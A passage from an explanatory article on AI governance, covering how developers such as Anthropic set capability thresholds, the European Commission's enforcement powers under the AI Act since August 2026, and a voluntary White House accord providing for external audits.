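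Developers still set and apply most of the formal thresholds. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains how it made its "key capability threshold" for autonomy testable, and covers external testing in a separate section.

### Who can act on a judgment now

The biggest legal change is in the European Union, where the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also call on a developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply. The Commission can therefore act on a finding, which neither institute had the right to do in 2024, but it would still need a defensible threshold and a test relevant to it.

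A law can require an outside audit, but if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy, the company still chooses the threshold. The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. The Associated Press describes the accord as a form of self-policing. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could still release a model that its auditor found had crossed a threshold.
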